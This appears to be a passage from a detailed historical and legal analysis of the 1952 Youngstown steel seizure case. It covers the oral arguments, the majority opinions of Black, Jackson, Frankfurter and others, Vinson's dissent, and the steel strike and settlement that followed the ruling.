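Perlman argued that Truman had a choice in December 1951 and took the newer route, the Wage Stabilization Board, which Congress had allowed for under the Defense Production Act. The companies had taken part in the Board's inquiry without protest. The union had postponed its strike for 99 days, 19 more than a court could have ordered. The Board had done everything a board of inquiry would have done, and had also recommended terms. Perlman said it would be unfair to make the men work another 80 days at their old wages.

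Arthur Goldberg, who appeared for the steelworkers' union, supported him on this point. He said the union had understood in December that Truman would use the Taft-Hartley Act if it refused to go to the Board. Before agreeing, the union had called some 2,500 delegates to Atlantic City, because it expected the Board to recommend less than it was asking for and could hardly return to its original demands afterwards. Frankfurter asked whether the Act had legally ceased to apply once the dispute went to the Board. "Not ceased to be, but it had been complied with," Goldberg replied. He took no position on whether the President had the power to seize the mills.

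The complaint of unfairness had merit, because a second delay would have benefited the companies at the union's expense. But Burton suggested that back pay could make up for the lost wages, and Goldberg conceded that "in a way" it would, although the companies were resisting it and some other contract terms could not be backdated. The 99 days also had not included a secret ballot. Perlman said that everyone now agreed the ballot was useless. That may well have been true, but Congress had not repealed the provision for it.

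The claim that the Board had replaced the Taft-Hartley Act was weaker. Perlman himself quoted a congressional subcommittee report that the President could use either the Board or the Act, or "both routes depending upon the circumstances". Truman had used both in a 1951 copper dispute, turning to Taft-Hartley after the strikers refused to return to work and the Board would not hear them. Davis added that section 503 of the Defense Production Act barred the government from taking any action on labour disputes that was inconsistent with the Taft-Hartley Act. Perlman could distinguish the copper case, because the Board had not investigated it, but he could not show that Congress had barred a president who had tried the Board from then using Taft-Hartley.

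Perlman also argued that an injunction would have come too late. A board had to report before the government could go to court, and the men would have walked out before it finished. Steel furnaces have to cool gradually and take days to restart, so he thought even a four- or five-day stoppage would cost millions of tons. Davis replied that in a longshoremen's strike, the government had appointed a board on one day and had an injunction on the fourth day. In the strike of copper and other non-ferrous metal workers, the process had taken five days.

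On these figures, Truman might have obtained an injunction before the steel strike began. The union gave 96 hours' notice on 4 April. A board appointed that day could have used the Wage Stabilization Board's findings, since it only had to describe the dispute, not solve it. Appointing a board might have disrupted the last days of bargaining, and the union might have persuaded a judge that it had already waited long enough. The administration had not tested either risk. An 80-day injunction granted on 8 April would have lasted until 27 June, more than three weeks longer than the seizure did.

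A better question was whether the steelworkers would have obeyed an injunction. Perlman said there had been strikes before, during or after the injunction period in all nine disputes in which the government had used the Taft-Hartley Act. Coal miners had stayed out in defiance of a court order, and a maritime strike had gone on for three months after the 80-day injunction period ended. But a strike before an injunction does not show that injunctions fail, and a strike after one shows only that the delay did not produce a settlement. The miners were Perlman's only clear example of defiance, and when Vinson and Clark asked him for details of the other cases, he repeatedly said he did not know.

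Perlman doubted that the government could obtain a Taft-Hartley injunction while it held the mills, because the Act dealt with disputes between a union and a private employer. Burton asked whether the President had therefore made the Act unavailable by seizing the mills. Perlman denied this, although his argument implied it.

### Compulsory orders and condemnation

Davis pointed out that section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which covered unfilled defence orders, had a special provision for steel. Under it, the government could make steel producers ration their output and could take over the mills of those that refused. Congress had therefore specifically considered the seizure of steel mills, and had authorised it for a failure to supply the government rather than for a labour dispute.

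Perlman said the government had not used section 18 because it would have had to place orders first. Jackson thought this exposed the weakness of the government's case, because Sawyer, to keep commerce in general supplied, had seized mills that had no direct contracts with the government. Perlman insisted that the seizure was for the war effort. His objection to section 18 was sound for the night of 8 April, when there were no unfilled orders under that section to justify a seizure. But the administration had known since November that a strike was possible, and it had not begun placing orders.

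Whether a failure caused by a strike would have met the conditions of section 18 is less certain. Clark mentioned a senator's report that the Justice Department had attributed Roosevelt's earlier seizures to the similar section 9 of the 1940 Act. Perlman said he did not think that was right. If it was, section 18 might have covered the steel strike too, but Roosevelt's seizures would no longer have been examples of a president acting without a statute.

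Section 201 of the Defense Production Act let the President requisition supplies, but for land and buildings he had to go to court. Perlman said this would probably have meant lawsuits in every federal district. Frankfurter answered that the government often took possession before such a suit was over. He also suggested that the government could requisition the steel itself, perhaps 80 per cent of a company's output. If the company could not deliver because its men were not working, he said, "I can see the argument for seizure".

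Perlman was right that section 201 was poorly suited to seizing an entire industry. The government would have had to file against dozens of companies, and requisitioning finished steel would not have produced more of it during a strike. But condemnation was a lawful way to take possession of a plant, and the main objection was the time it took to prepare. Like section 18, it would have been more useful if the administration had started work on it in the winter.

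### Why optional statutes still mattered

Under the Taft-Hartley Act, the President "may" appoint a board and "may" seek an injunction. When Vinson asked Davis if he agreed that Truman did not have to use the Act, Davis said, "Certainly." But this did not give Truman permission to invent another method, and Davis argued that the existence of the Act made Truman's choice of a "new and a different weapon" harder to defend.

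Of Perlman's arguments, the unused statutes most directly weakened the one from necessity. He told Douglas that the President could use his emergency power "in the absence of any other means to meet the emergency". The other means were therefore relevant even if Truman had no duty to try them. Perlman had to show that each would have failed, but he could show only that they were slow, unfair to the union or uncertain. Davis had already read out the strict test for emergencies in *United States v. Russell*, one of Perlman's main authorities.

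If the President could take a plant whenever defence required it, he would never need to place an order under section 18 or deposit money under section 201, so it was also unclear why Congress had set those conditions. Frankfurter apparently had this in mind when he told Perlman that someone with permission to pick fruit in an orchard at any time needs no separate permission for a rainy day. When Perlman said this was not the government's position, Frankfurter replied, "Then I do not understand it."

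Congress had also refused to authorise seizure as a remedy for strikes when it debated the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report of the case. Senator Robert Taft explained that the sponsors did not want "an ultimate resort to compulsory arbitration, or to seizure" in the bargaining process, because whichever side expected better terms from the government would stop bargaining seriously. Frankfurter asked Perlman to address this explanation, and Perlman promised that he would. Harold Heiss, a lawyer for unions at railways then under government seizure, finally read it to the Court.

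The government answered in writing that Congress had rejected seizure only as a routine remedy and had not forbidden it in an emergency. That reading is possible, since refusing to grant a power does not ban the use of one that already exists. But Taft was explaining the part of the Act that dealt with national emergencies, and his fear closely matched the steel dispute. The union hoped for more from Sawyer than from the companies, and Goldberg confirmed that the Court's freeze on wages had ended the bargaining. Congress had also provided that if 80 days of talks failed, the President would report and Congress would decide what to do next. Minton, who later voted for Truman, called the Act "a deliberate choice by Congress of collective bargaining instead of seizing the property".

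The justices were less willing to say that a president could never act without a statute. When Heiss took that position, Jackson asked him to imagine troops bound for Korea, stranded at San Francisco because the railways had stopped, while six senators filibustered a bill. Heiss said the President would have to wait for Congress, and that senators were unlikely to behave so badly. Minton remarked that the President was "on the job 365 days every year".

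Heiss had no good answer to Jackson, but the steel companies did not need one, because Truman had a lawful method. Burton raised this narrower argument when he asked Heiss whether, if the President did have some inherent power, Congress had removed it by acting on the same subject. Heiss agreed that it had. In June, Burton wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* that Congress had given the President at least two procedures for an emergency of this kind, including the Taft-Hartley Act.

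## 2 June: how the majority answered the government

Six justices ruled on 2 June that the seizure was unlawful, and each wrote an opinion. Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court, which gives the official grounds for the decision. Frankfurter, Douglas, Jackson and Burton joined it, while Clark agreed only with the result. The six disagreed about whether a president may ever act in an emergency without a statute.

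### Combined powers and the making of law

Perlman had argued that the President's powers, taken together, authorised the seizure. Black instead considered what kind of power Truman had used, and concluded that it was the power to make law. Like a statute, Executive Order 10340 gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy, and authorised an official to make further rules under it. The Constitution limits a president's part in lawmaking to recommending and vetoing bills. Black thought the Take Care Clause weakened the government's case, because a duty to execute the laws implies that someone else makes them.

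If the seizure was lawmaking, no combination of executive powers could authorise it. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision therefore lists the rejection of the combined-powers argument as a separate holding, although Black said little about how the powers might combine.

Black's reasoning depends on the premise that if Congress could have done something by statute, a president may not do it alone. Frankfurter joined the opinion but thought the separation of powers "more complicated and flexible" than Black made it appear. One difficulty for Black's premise was President Taft's withdrawal of public oil land, which the Court had upheld in *Midwest Oil* although the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for federal property. The political scientist Adler (2002) defends Black in *The Steel Seizure Case and Inherent Presidential Power*, pointing out that the Court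 upheld Taft's action because Congress had consented through long acquiescence. That reconciles the two decisions, but it also means that Congress can sometimes authorise a president to act without passing a law.

Black answered the Commander-in-Chief Clause argument in one paragraph. He said that the government's cases concerned commanders fighting in a theatre of war. He accepted that a theatre of war might be "an expanding concept", but said that the clause still did not let a president take private property to stop a labour dispute from halting production. He did not discuss *Alexander v. United States*, the Pennsylvania farm case, which was the government's best evidence that the military could lawfully take property far from any fighting.

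### The Vesting Clause and the troops in Korea

Jackson examined the clauses one at a time. He quoted Perlman's claim that the Vesting Clause granted every executive power of which the government was capable, and asked why the framers had then "bothered to add several specific items, including some trifling ones". For example, Article II expressly lets the President require written opinions from the heads of departments, a provision he would not need if he already held all executive power. Jackson concluded that the clause gives the President the powers that Article II then lists, and is not "a grant in bulk of all conceivable executive power".

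In April, Baldridge had relied on the words "herein granted" in the Constitution's article on Congress. The Constitutional Convention's drafting committee added them only on 12 September 1787, in the Convention's last days, and Adler found nothing in the debates to suggest that anyone meant the change to enlarge the president's powers. James Wilson, a leading advocate of a strong executive, had told the delegates that the only strictly executive powers were executing the laws and appointing officers. This is good evidence against Baldridge's reading. Jackson put less trust in such material because he thought a century and a half of debate had produced apt quotations for both sides, which "largely cancel each other".

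Perlman had also argued that Truman's power to seize the mills came partly from his having sent troops to Korea on his own authority, since the troops needed steel. Jackson found no doctrine "more sinister and alarming", because it would let a president, who already had great freedom in foreign affairs, enlarge his power at home by sending an army abroad.

Jackson also relied on the text of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to "raise and support Armies" and to "provide and maintain a Navy", making the supply of the armed forces primarily its responsibility. Even in wartime, the Third Amendment lets the government house soldiers in a private home only as a law prescribes. If the President needs a statute to do that, it is hard to see how he could seize the steel industry without one. Jackson wrote that commanding the Army and Navy did not also make the President "Commander in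 Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

Justice Jackson would give a president the widest latitude in using force against the outside world. But he objected to using military power at home because of a lawful disagreement between an industry and its workers, which he distinguished from a rebellion.

Jackson answered the remaining argument, necessity, by pointing out that the framers knew about emergencies and still made almost no express provision for extraordinary powers, apart from allowing the suspension of habeas corpus during rebellion or invasion. He suspected they had foreseen that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He also compared Germany, France and Britain. Germany's Weimar constitution allowed the president to suspend individual rights temporarily without parliament's agreement. Governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years,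 and after Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights once more, nobody restored them. In France and Britain, parliament granted the emergency powers and could take them back. Jackson concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

The German example was a better answer to Baldridge, who had denied Congress and the courts any control, than to Perlman, who said that Truman would obey whatever Congress enacted. Against Perlman, Jackson argued more practically that judges did not need to supply emergency powers, because Congress could grant them quickly and easily and had often done so in advance. In 1939 the Attorney General had counted 99 statutes granting such powers.

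### The practice of earlier presidents

Black had held that earlier seizures could not take away Congress's power to make law. Frankfurter gave past practice more weight. He thought a long executive practice could show what "executive Power" means if it was systematic and unbroken, Congress knew of it, and nobody had ever questioned it. The practice in *Midwest Oil* met this test, because presidents had withdrawn public land from private claims 252 times in 80 years.

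Frankfurter then went through the seizures of businesses:

- **Lincoln** took over railways where fighting had already cut off troops on their way to the capital, and Congress ratified his order.
- **Wilson** seized industrial facilities 11 times, each time under a statute or at least claiming to act under one.
- **Franklin Roosevelt** made 12 seizures before the War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943. Existing law authorised three, and six followed the declaration of war in December 1941.

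That left three seizures, all between June and December 1941. Frankfurter said that three isolated examples in six months were not a settled practice, without deciding whether the seizures were lawful.

Frankfurter's answer was much better than Pine's comparison with a stolen wallet because it did not have to assume that earlier presidents had broken the law. The government could object that he excluded the wartime seizures only because Congress had not declared war in Korea, but counting them would have raised the total to nine in about two years, still far from the record in *Midwest Oil*.

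One of the three was the North American Aviation seizure, which Jackson had defended as Attorney General. His opinion repeated the distinctions he had drawn at oral argument and added others. The aircraft workers had struck in breach of their contract, and pickets had forcibly kept other employees away from government property in the plant. National labour leaders had approved the seizure. Congress had also authorised the seizure of plants that refused government orders, so Jackson thought Roosevelt had followed its policy. He added that a judge could not treat press statements by an interested party's lawyer as legal authority, "even if the advocate was himself".

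Jackson's argument about congressional policy is less convincing than his earlier points about the company's contracts and its owners' consent. Perlman could have said that Truman too had acted consistently with a seizure statute, section 18 of the Selective Service Act, without following its procedure. Jackson also dismissed Clark's 1949 letter to the Senate, whose examples rested on statutes.

Jackson thought presidents had usually been more careful than their lawyers' claims suggested. Before the United States entered the First World War, Wilson told Congress that he probably had the power to arm merchant ships, but asked for its approval anyway. When Roosevelt closed the country's banks in March 1933, he relied only on a 1917 statute, although two days earlier he had spoken of asking Congress for powers as great as those needed against an invasion. These examples weaken the claim that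 presidents had established an independent power by using it, though they do not prove that either president lacked one.

### What Congress had decided

The government had argued that Congress rejected seizure in 1947 only as a routine remedy for strikes, but Frankfurter read the rejection as a prohibition. Congress had authorised seizures in at least 16 statutes since 1916, always with conditions or limits. In 1947, however, the House voted by more than three to one against a proposal to allow seizure. Frankfurter thought Congress had withheld the power "as though it had said so in so many words".

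Frankfurter found support in Truman's 1947 veto of the Taft-Hartley Act. Truman had complained then that if a strike continued after the injunction, he would have to "transfer the whole problem to the Congress". Frankfurter took this to show that Truman understood Congress wanted to decide what happened next. In Frankfurter's view, the Act called for the president to report to Congress on the failed attempts to reach a settlement and request any seizure power he needed, and Truman's messages to Congress in April 1952 did not meet this requirement.

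The Korean War had not changed the law either. Truman asked for many new powers in 1950 and received most of them, but he never asked for authority to seize plants in labour disputes. During the debate on the Defense Production Act, Senator Irving Ives said that Congress expected to stay in session or take only short recesses, and would be "readily available" to legislate if a serious strike threatened.

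Frankfurter's evidence is strong, but it does not quite show that Congress banned seizures. Tanenhaus (1956), in *The Supreme Court and Presidential Power*, called it debatable whether Congress had meant to prohibit them, since it had rejected a grant of seizure power without expressly forbidding the President to act.

Burton avoided some of this difficulty by not deciding whether the Wage Stabilization Board's inquiry was a fair substitute for Taft-Hartley. He wrote that Congress had authorised both procedures and that neither included seizure, so using up one or both of them could not give Truman a power that Congress had reserved for itself.

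Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme*, in which a captain had to pay damages for following President Adams's order. He took from it the rule that when Congress has laid down procedures for a type of crisis, the President must follow them. Truman had tried mediation under the Defense Production Act but had not used the procedures in Taft-Hartley or the Selective Service Act.

Clark considered section 18 of the Selective Service Act a real alternative. Earlier laws had allowed seizure when a producer "refused" to supply the government, but section 18 also covered one that "fails" to do so. That wording might cover a company that could not deliver because its workers were on strike. The government could seize a plant without first ordering its entire output.

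Perlman had told the Court that the government would have had to place orders before it could seize the mills under section 18. Clark used an example from the First World War to show how little time this might take. On 13 September 1918 the government served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant the same day. Truman's lawyers had not explained why the government could not have complied with section 18 in time. Their best reply would have been that the section covered only goods for the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, while Truman wanted steel for the whole economy. But this would have made the seizure look less like a military necessity.

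### The duty to pay

Perlman had offered just compensation as one of the limits that made the President's claim reasonable. Douglas used it to argue against the seizure. The government must pay the owner when it takes over a plant, even for only a week, and the Constitution gives the power to raise that money to Congress, not the President. Douglas concluded that only the branch able to pay for a seizure can authorise one or make it lawful afterwards.

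Douglas answered two of Perlman's limits with this argument, since neither the promise to pay nor the short duration of the seizure removed the need for Congress to authorize it. But he had to make an exception for wartime seizures in connection with military operations, which he said in a footnote were "in a different category", citing *United States v. Russell*, the case of the Mississippi steamers. If an officer can commit the government to pay for a steamboat without asking Congress, the power to pay does not by itself settle who may order a taking. Douglas therefore still needed Black's distinction between military operations and a labour dispute at home.

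He also accepted that a president might seize property first and that Congress might ratify the seizure later. Adler argues that the founders dealt with emergencies this way. In 1807, after a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake* while Congress was in recess, President Jefferson spent money that Congress had not appropriated. He then explained his actions to Congress and asked for its approval, which it gave. Representative Samuel Dana said that if Congress had condemned the spending, the officers responsible would have had to bear the loss.

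Under this older practice, a president who acted without authority risked Congress refusing to protect him. Truman claimed his seizure was already lawful, and his lawyers wanted it to stand unless Congress passed a law to end it.

### Jackson's three categories

Jackson thought that a president's power depends partly on what Congress has done about the same subject. He described three situations, and called the scheme "somewhat over-simplified":

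1. **Congress has authorised the action**, expressly or by implication. The President's power is at its greatest, because he can use his own powers and any that Congress can delegate.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The President has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority or its division is uncertain. If Congress does nothing, a president may in practice be able to act. Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than abstract legal theory.
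3. **The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress.** His power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on his own powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject, so he wins only if Congress has no power to control what he did.

The government had conceded that no statute authorised the steel seizure, so the seizure could not be treated as authorised by Congress. Perlman's late attempt to cite the Defense Production Act did not undo that concession. Because of it, the government also could not rely on the broad language of *Curtiss-Wright* and *Hirabayashi*, since Congress had supported the President in both cases.

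The government also could not claim that Congress had left the seizure of private property unregulated. Jackson identified three relevant policies, in the Selective Service Act, the Defense Production Act and the Taft-Hartley Act, and found Truman's seizure inconsistent with all of them.

Jackson decided that Congress had already exercised its control over seizures. Truman had therefore acted against the will of Congress, and could win only if the seizure of strikebound industries was "within his domain and beyond control by Congress". Perlman could hardly argue this, because he had built his case on Truman's promise to obey any law Congress passed.

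Under Jackson's scheme, the outcome depended on how a judge read the statutes. A judge who thought that Congress had merely failed to provide for seizure in 1947 would have treated the case as one of congressional silence, and might have given weight to the war and the need for steel. Complying with section 18 could have helped Truman even more. If he had placed defence orders with the companies and then seized the plants that failed to fill them, he could have claimed the authority of Congress.

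### Whether a president ever has emergency power without a statute

The Court did not have to decide whether a president may act in an emergency that Congress has not addressed, but the justices revealed much about their views.

| Justice | Emergency power without a statute? | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No, if it means making law | Congress alone has the lawmaking power "in both good and bad times" |
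| Douglas | No, outside military operations | "the emergency did not create power" |
| Jackson | No undefined power, but some room where Congress is silent | The President "does not enjoy unmentioned powers", but congressional inaction may "enable, if not invite" him to act |
| Frankfurter | Left open | He put aside what the President could do "if there had been no legislation whatever" |
| Burton | Left open for invasion or attack | "We do not face the issue" of his power in "such catastrophic situations" |
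| Clark | Yes | The Constitution grants "extensive authority in times of grave and imperative national emergency" |
| Vinson, Reed and Minton, dissenting | Yes | Presidents should be free to take "at least interim action" to carry out essential legislative programmes |

Four justices therefore accepted some emergency power without a specific statute. Black and Douglas came closest to denying such a power altogether, and Jackson would be a third if his rejection of "inherent" power is given more weight than his "zone of twilight". Neither view had the five votes needed for a majority.

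Tanenhaus separated Black and Douglas, who would confine a president to powers specifically granted by the Constitution or by statute, from the other seven justices, who would not rule out every use of inherent power. He argued that the main question for those seven was whether Congress had forbidden the seizure. The dissenters described the majority similarly, saying that some of its members required express statutory authority in a crisis, while others relied on their reading of particular statutes.

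Adler reads the decision as a rejection of inherent power by all six justices in the majority. In support of this reading, four of them joined Black's opinion in full, and even Clark found the seizure unlawful. Adler thinks Burton's exception for attacks adds little, because the framers always expected the President to repel an invasion. He thinks Clark's broader statement answers a question nobody had asked. He also doubts that *Little v. Barreme* supports it. Chief Justice Marshall said there only that it was "by no means clear" that Adams lacked the power, and he was writing about a limited war that Congress had regulated by statute.

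Adler is right that no member of the majority thought Truman could seize the mills after Congress had dealt with the subject. But his objection to Clark applies to both sides. If the case did not raise the question of what a president may do when Congress is silent, the result required neither Clark's acceptance of a power to act in that situation nor a general denial of it. Tanenhaus probably counts Jackson too readily among the supporters of inherent power. Jackson was willing to read the President's listed powers generously, but that does not mean he recognised an unlisted one.

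Frankfurter was the most specific about the questions he left open. He did not decide whether the President could seize property when Congress had passed no relevant law, or could do so "for a short, explicitly temporary period" that would end automatically unless Congress approved the seizure. Truman had called his seizure temporary, but under Executive Order 10340 it was to last until Sawyer judged that the government no longer needed the mills.

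## Chief Justice Vinson's dissent and the test of the strike that followed

Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He argued that the seizure was lawful because it was a temporary way to carry out laws Congress had already passed. This argument was much stronger than Baldridge's claim of unlimited power and somewhat stronger than Perlman's. Vinson also insisted that any stoppage in steel production would immediately endanger the country. The steelworkers went on strike the day the dissent was issued and stayed out for more than seven weeks.

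### From the defence programme to the steel mills

Vinson began with the emergency. American forces had been fighting in Korea for almost two years and had suffered more than 108,000 casualties. Nobody had contradicted the officials' affidavits about the need for steel. Vinson saw no reason to expect a short strike, because the companies and the union had bargained for months over more than 100 issues. The companies' lawyers had said that the mills would run again "sooner or later", but Vinson replied that this meant "too little and too late" for soldiers who needed ammunition.

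Vinson then showed how far Congress had committed the country to rearmament. The Senate had approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2, and later the North Atlantic Treaty. Congress raised appropriations for the Department of Defense from an average of less than $13 billion a year before the Korean War to $48 billion for 1951 and $60 billion for 1952. It had also passed the Defense Production Act, partly to control prices. A Senate committee that reviewed the Act in 1951 used steel to illustrate the danger of inflation, because even before the war, mills running above their rated capacity could not meet civilian demand.

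Truman had two programmes to carry out, one to buy weapons and one to hold down prices. A strike would disrupt the weapons programme. Truman might have prevented a strike by allowing the companies the price increase they wanted, but Vinson accepted his view that this would wreck the price programme. Vinson therefore saw seizing the mills as the only way to carry out both.

Vinson took his legal principle from a speech that John Marshall made as a congressman, before he became Chief Justice. President John Adams had ordered the arrest of Jonathan Robbins under an extradition treaty, and critics in Congress objected that Congress had passed no statute on how to carry out the treaty. Marshall answered that Congress could prescribe a method, but that until it did, the executive had a duty to perform the treaty "by any means it possesses". Vinson added a long list of presidents who had acted first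 in a crisis and left Congress to respond. Perlman had already cited most of these examples in his brief.

Vinson believed that Truman had done the same by reporting to Congress and promising to accept its decision, and that no statute forbade the seizure. He compared the order to a judicial stay, which keeps matters as they are until a court can decide a case.

### What Vinson improved

Perlman had relied heavily on a broad reading of the Vesting Clause. Vinson also praised a strong presidency, but he based the seizure mainly on the Take Care Clause. A president who invokes that clause has to name the laws he is carrying out, so Vinson could say that Truman had not relied only on "his own notions of the public welfare".

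Vinson was also clearer than Perlman about whether Congress could end the seizure. Perlman had wavered on this at oral argument, but Vinson described Sawyer's possession of the mills as temporary and "subject to congressional direction". He justified the seizure as a way to save the defence and price programmes until Congress could act, so that justification would end once Congress acted.

Vinson also dropped most of the government's arguments for keeping judges out of the dispute. He assumed that Sawyer was not immune from an injunction and that the companies could get one if the order was unconstitutional. He assumed, without deciding, that a court could check whether the emergency was real.

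Vinson's cleverest authority was the brief that John W. Davis, now the steel companies' lawyer, had filed as Solicitor General in the *Midwest Oil* case. Davis had argued that the President could act in some areas until Congress legislated on them. He had also said that the President's constitutional duties, "taken collectively", made him the active force in the government, which comes close to Perlman's argument from combined powers. But Davis had written that the President could not disregard the wishes of Congress once it had expressed them on a subject within its control. The brief therefore helped Vinson only if Congress had not yet expressed its wishes about seizure.

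### Whether a duty to execute the laws includes the power to seize

The Supreme Court majority denied that Truman was executing the laws. Black wrote that Truman's order directed that "a presidential policy be executed in a manner prescribed by the President". This was a little unfair to Vinson, because Congress had chosen to rearm and to control prices. But it was Truman, not Congress, who had chosen to keep steel production going by taking over one side's property in a wage dispute.

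Marshall's defence of Adams does not close this gap. The treaty obliged the United States to hand over a particular person, and an arrest was the obvious way to do it, whereas the defence laws set out a large programme of purchases and left many ways of dealing with a strike. Marshall also spoke of the means that the executive "possesses", and the dispute in the steel case was over whether the President possessed the power to take a mill.

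Vinson tried to show that the President had the power to seize the mills. The federal government can take private property for public use, but the Constitution does not expressly assign that power to Congress. Vinson thought it wrong to leave the President helpless by finding that an unassigned power belonged to Congress alone. The best reply is that the Necessary and Proper Clause leaves such means to Congress. The companies had made this argument to Perlman, and Black repeated it.

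Goldsmith and Manning (2006) accept a narrower version of Vinson's idea in *The President's Completion Power*. They argue that a president may fill in the incidental details needed to carry out a legislative scheme, even if Congress has not authorised him to. They regard the wide use of this power as a partial vindication of Vinson's "neglected dissent". Their theory explains why a president does not need a separate statute for every administrative step, but it is much harder to describe the seizure of most of the steel industry as an incidental detail.

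### Whether Congress had left the question open

Vinson pointed out that Congress had authorised the seizure of plants that failed to fill defence orders, even when an order was not crucial. He thought Congress could hardly have meant to forbid seizures that the whole defence programme depended on. But the objection Frankfurter had put to Perlman with his example of the orchard applied here too. If Vinson was right, the conditions Congress had set would mean little.

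The most serious gap in the dissent is that Vinson did not deal, in the body of his opinion, with Congress's refusal to include a seizure power in the Taft-Hartley Act when it debated the Act in 1947. Black, Frankfurter, Burton and Clark all relied on that refusal. Vinson argued instead that the Act was not the only lawful way to handle a defence strike. Congress had extended the Defense Production Act in 1951 after hearing about the Wage Stabilization Board's work on labour disputes, and the House had defeated attempts to end that work.

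This was good evidence that Truman could send the steel dispute to the Board, but weak evidence that he could seize the mills when the Board failed to settle it, because the Board had no power to seize anything. Frankfurter quoted a Senate committee that had studied the Board in 1951 and had described it as "an additional tool, not a substitute" for existing labour law.

### What reporting to Congress could cure

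Truman's messages are good evidence that he did not intend to defy Congress. But they did not give him authority he lacked, and his promise was narrower than Vinson made it sound. Truman said he would obey a law that ended the seizure, but he did not promise to sign one. If he vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

The comparison with a judicial stay fails for the same reason. A court that grants a stay still has to decide the case, and the stay ends when it rules. Congress did not have to act, so the seizure could have continued for as long as its members disagreed. A stay also leaves the parties roughly where they were, whereas Truman's order let Sawyer change wages. Herlihy and colleagues record that at the White House talks in early May, Truman threatened to order a wage increase unless the two sides settled promptly.

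Vinson could have met much of this objection by holding that an emergency seizure lapses after a short period unless Congress approves it. A president would then need a majority in Congress to continue the seizure, rather than his opponents needing two-thirds to stop it. Frankfurter had left open whether a temporary seizure of this kind would be lawful.

Without a deadline, the limits in the dissent are a programme enacted by Congress, a real emergency, temporary possession and the right of Congress to override the President. These are tighter than Baldridge's limits, but they would not protect a small business. Vinson said the Court did not have to consider the seizure of "a farm, a corner grocery store or even a single industrial plant". Yet he relied on Roosevelt's seizure of a single aircraft plant in 1941, and stressed that the stoppage there was minor compared with a national steel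 strike. If Roosevelt acted lawfully, a president can seize a plant without a threat to a whole industry.

Vinson's dissent was strongest in its attack on the majority. He accused it of a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, in which the President may only send Congress a message and wait, however grave the danger. The criticism was fair to Black, who made no exception for emergencies, but less fair to Frankfurter, Burton and Clark, who ruled against Truman largely because Congress had already provided for this kind of crisis.

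Time criticised Vinson for arguing that the country's treaties helped to justify the seizure, and called this an "extraordinary proposition" that was entirely his own. Perlman had already made the argument in May. The magazine treated Jackson's warning about presidents who gain power at home by sending troops abroad as the answer to Vinson's argument. That warning applied to Korea, where Truman had acted on his own authority, but it was a weaker answer on the North Atlantic Treaty, which the Senate had approved and Congress had paid to carry out.

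### Truman's return to Congress

Truman gave up the mills as soon as the Court ruled. About 560,000 steelworkers walked out, followed by some 30,000 iron-ore miners. The companies and the union negotiated from 5 to 9 June. The companies said their new wage offer averaged 16 cents an hour, while the union put the average at 13.3 cents. They also still disagreed about the union shop.

On 10 June, in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike*, Truman (1952) asked for a law that would let the government run the mills until the dispute ended. Special boards would propose fair compensation for the owners and the workers. He quoted Black, Frankfurter and Jackson to show that Congress could authorise a seizure that he could not order alone.

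Truman offered Congress the Taft-Hartley Act as a second choice, asking it to let him go straight to court for an injunction without appointing a board of inquiry. But he strongly advised against this, repeating Perlman's arguments that an injunction would be unfair to the workers and might not keep them on the job. He added that the companies would have no reason to settle while an injunction was in force, and that a board might need a week or ten days to report.

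The Senate rejected Truman's request the same day and asked him to use the Taft-Hartley Act. It also rejected other seizure plans. Senator Burnet Maybank's proposal for a new wage and price board, with a procedure for seizing plants in certain cases, failed by 68 votes to 12, according to Voteview's *82nd Congress > Senate > Vote 270* (1952). On 11 June, Senator Wayne Morse's procedure for seizing plants vital to national security failed by 54 to 26, as Voteview's *82nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274* (1952) records. Congress then included a recommendation to use Taft-Hartley in its amendments to the Defense Production Act, which took effect on 1 July. It also replaced the Wage Stabilization Board with a new board that had almost no role in labour disputes.

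Truman still refused. His complaint about fairness was reasonable, but his use of an injunction against another strike six months later makes his prediction that one might be futile look weaker. In August about 1,600 members of the same union went on strike at an American Locomotive plant in Dunkirk, New York, which made pipe for atomic energy plants. Truman appointed a Taft-Hartley board on 3 December. It reported on 11 December, the next day a court ordered the strike to stop, and most of the strikers were back at work by the middle of the month.

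One plant is poor evidence of how half a million steelworkers would have behaved. But the Dunkirk dispute was among those Truman had sent to the Wage Stabilization Board in December 1951, so referring a dispute to the Board did not prevent him from using Taft-Hartley afterwards. The union's position at Dunkirk differed in that the Board had lost its powers before it could recommend terms there. A nine-day delay would have mattered little in a strike that lasted more than seven weeks. If Truman had appointed a Taft-Hartley board of inquiry on 10 June and it had worked at the same speed, an injunction could have kept the mills open into September.

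### The settlement

The companies and the union reached a two-year agreement on 24 July. Truman said in a statement (Truman Library, 1952) that union president Philip Murray and Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel had told him that six major companies had agreed on the important issues. The union sent its members back to work on 26 July, after the ore miners settled too. A few smaller mills stayed shut until the end of August.

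| | Board's proposal, March | Companies' offer, early April | Settlement, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly raise | 12.5 cents, then two further raises of 2.5 cents | 9 cents | 12.5 cents on the lowest rate, with more for higher grades |
| Backdated to | 1 January | 1 March | 1 March |
| Fringe benefits, per hour | 5.1 cents in 1952, with 3.2 cents more in 1953 | Slightly more than 5 cents | Slightly more than 5 cents |
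| Union membership | Union shop | No union shop | New employees apply to join but may withdraw after 15 to 30 days |

The companies had raised their wage offer to 12.5 cents before the Supreme Court heard the case, so the strike was largely about the union shop. The union won only a compromise that let employees who were not already members stay out of the union.

On the day of the settlement, the government allowed steel prices to rise by an average of $5.65 a ton. This was almost twice the $2.84 that price officials had said the Capehart amendment permitted and slightly more than Truman had said the Board's terms would cost the companies, but less than half the $12 he had accused them of demanding.

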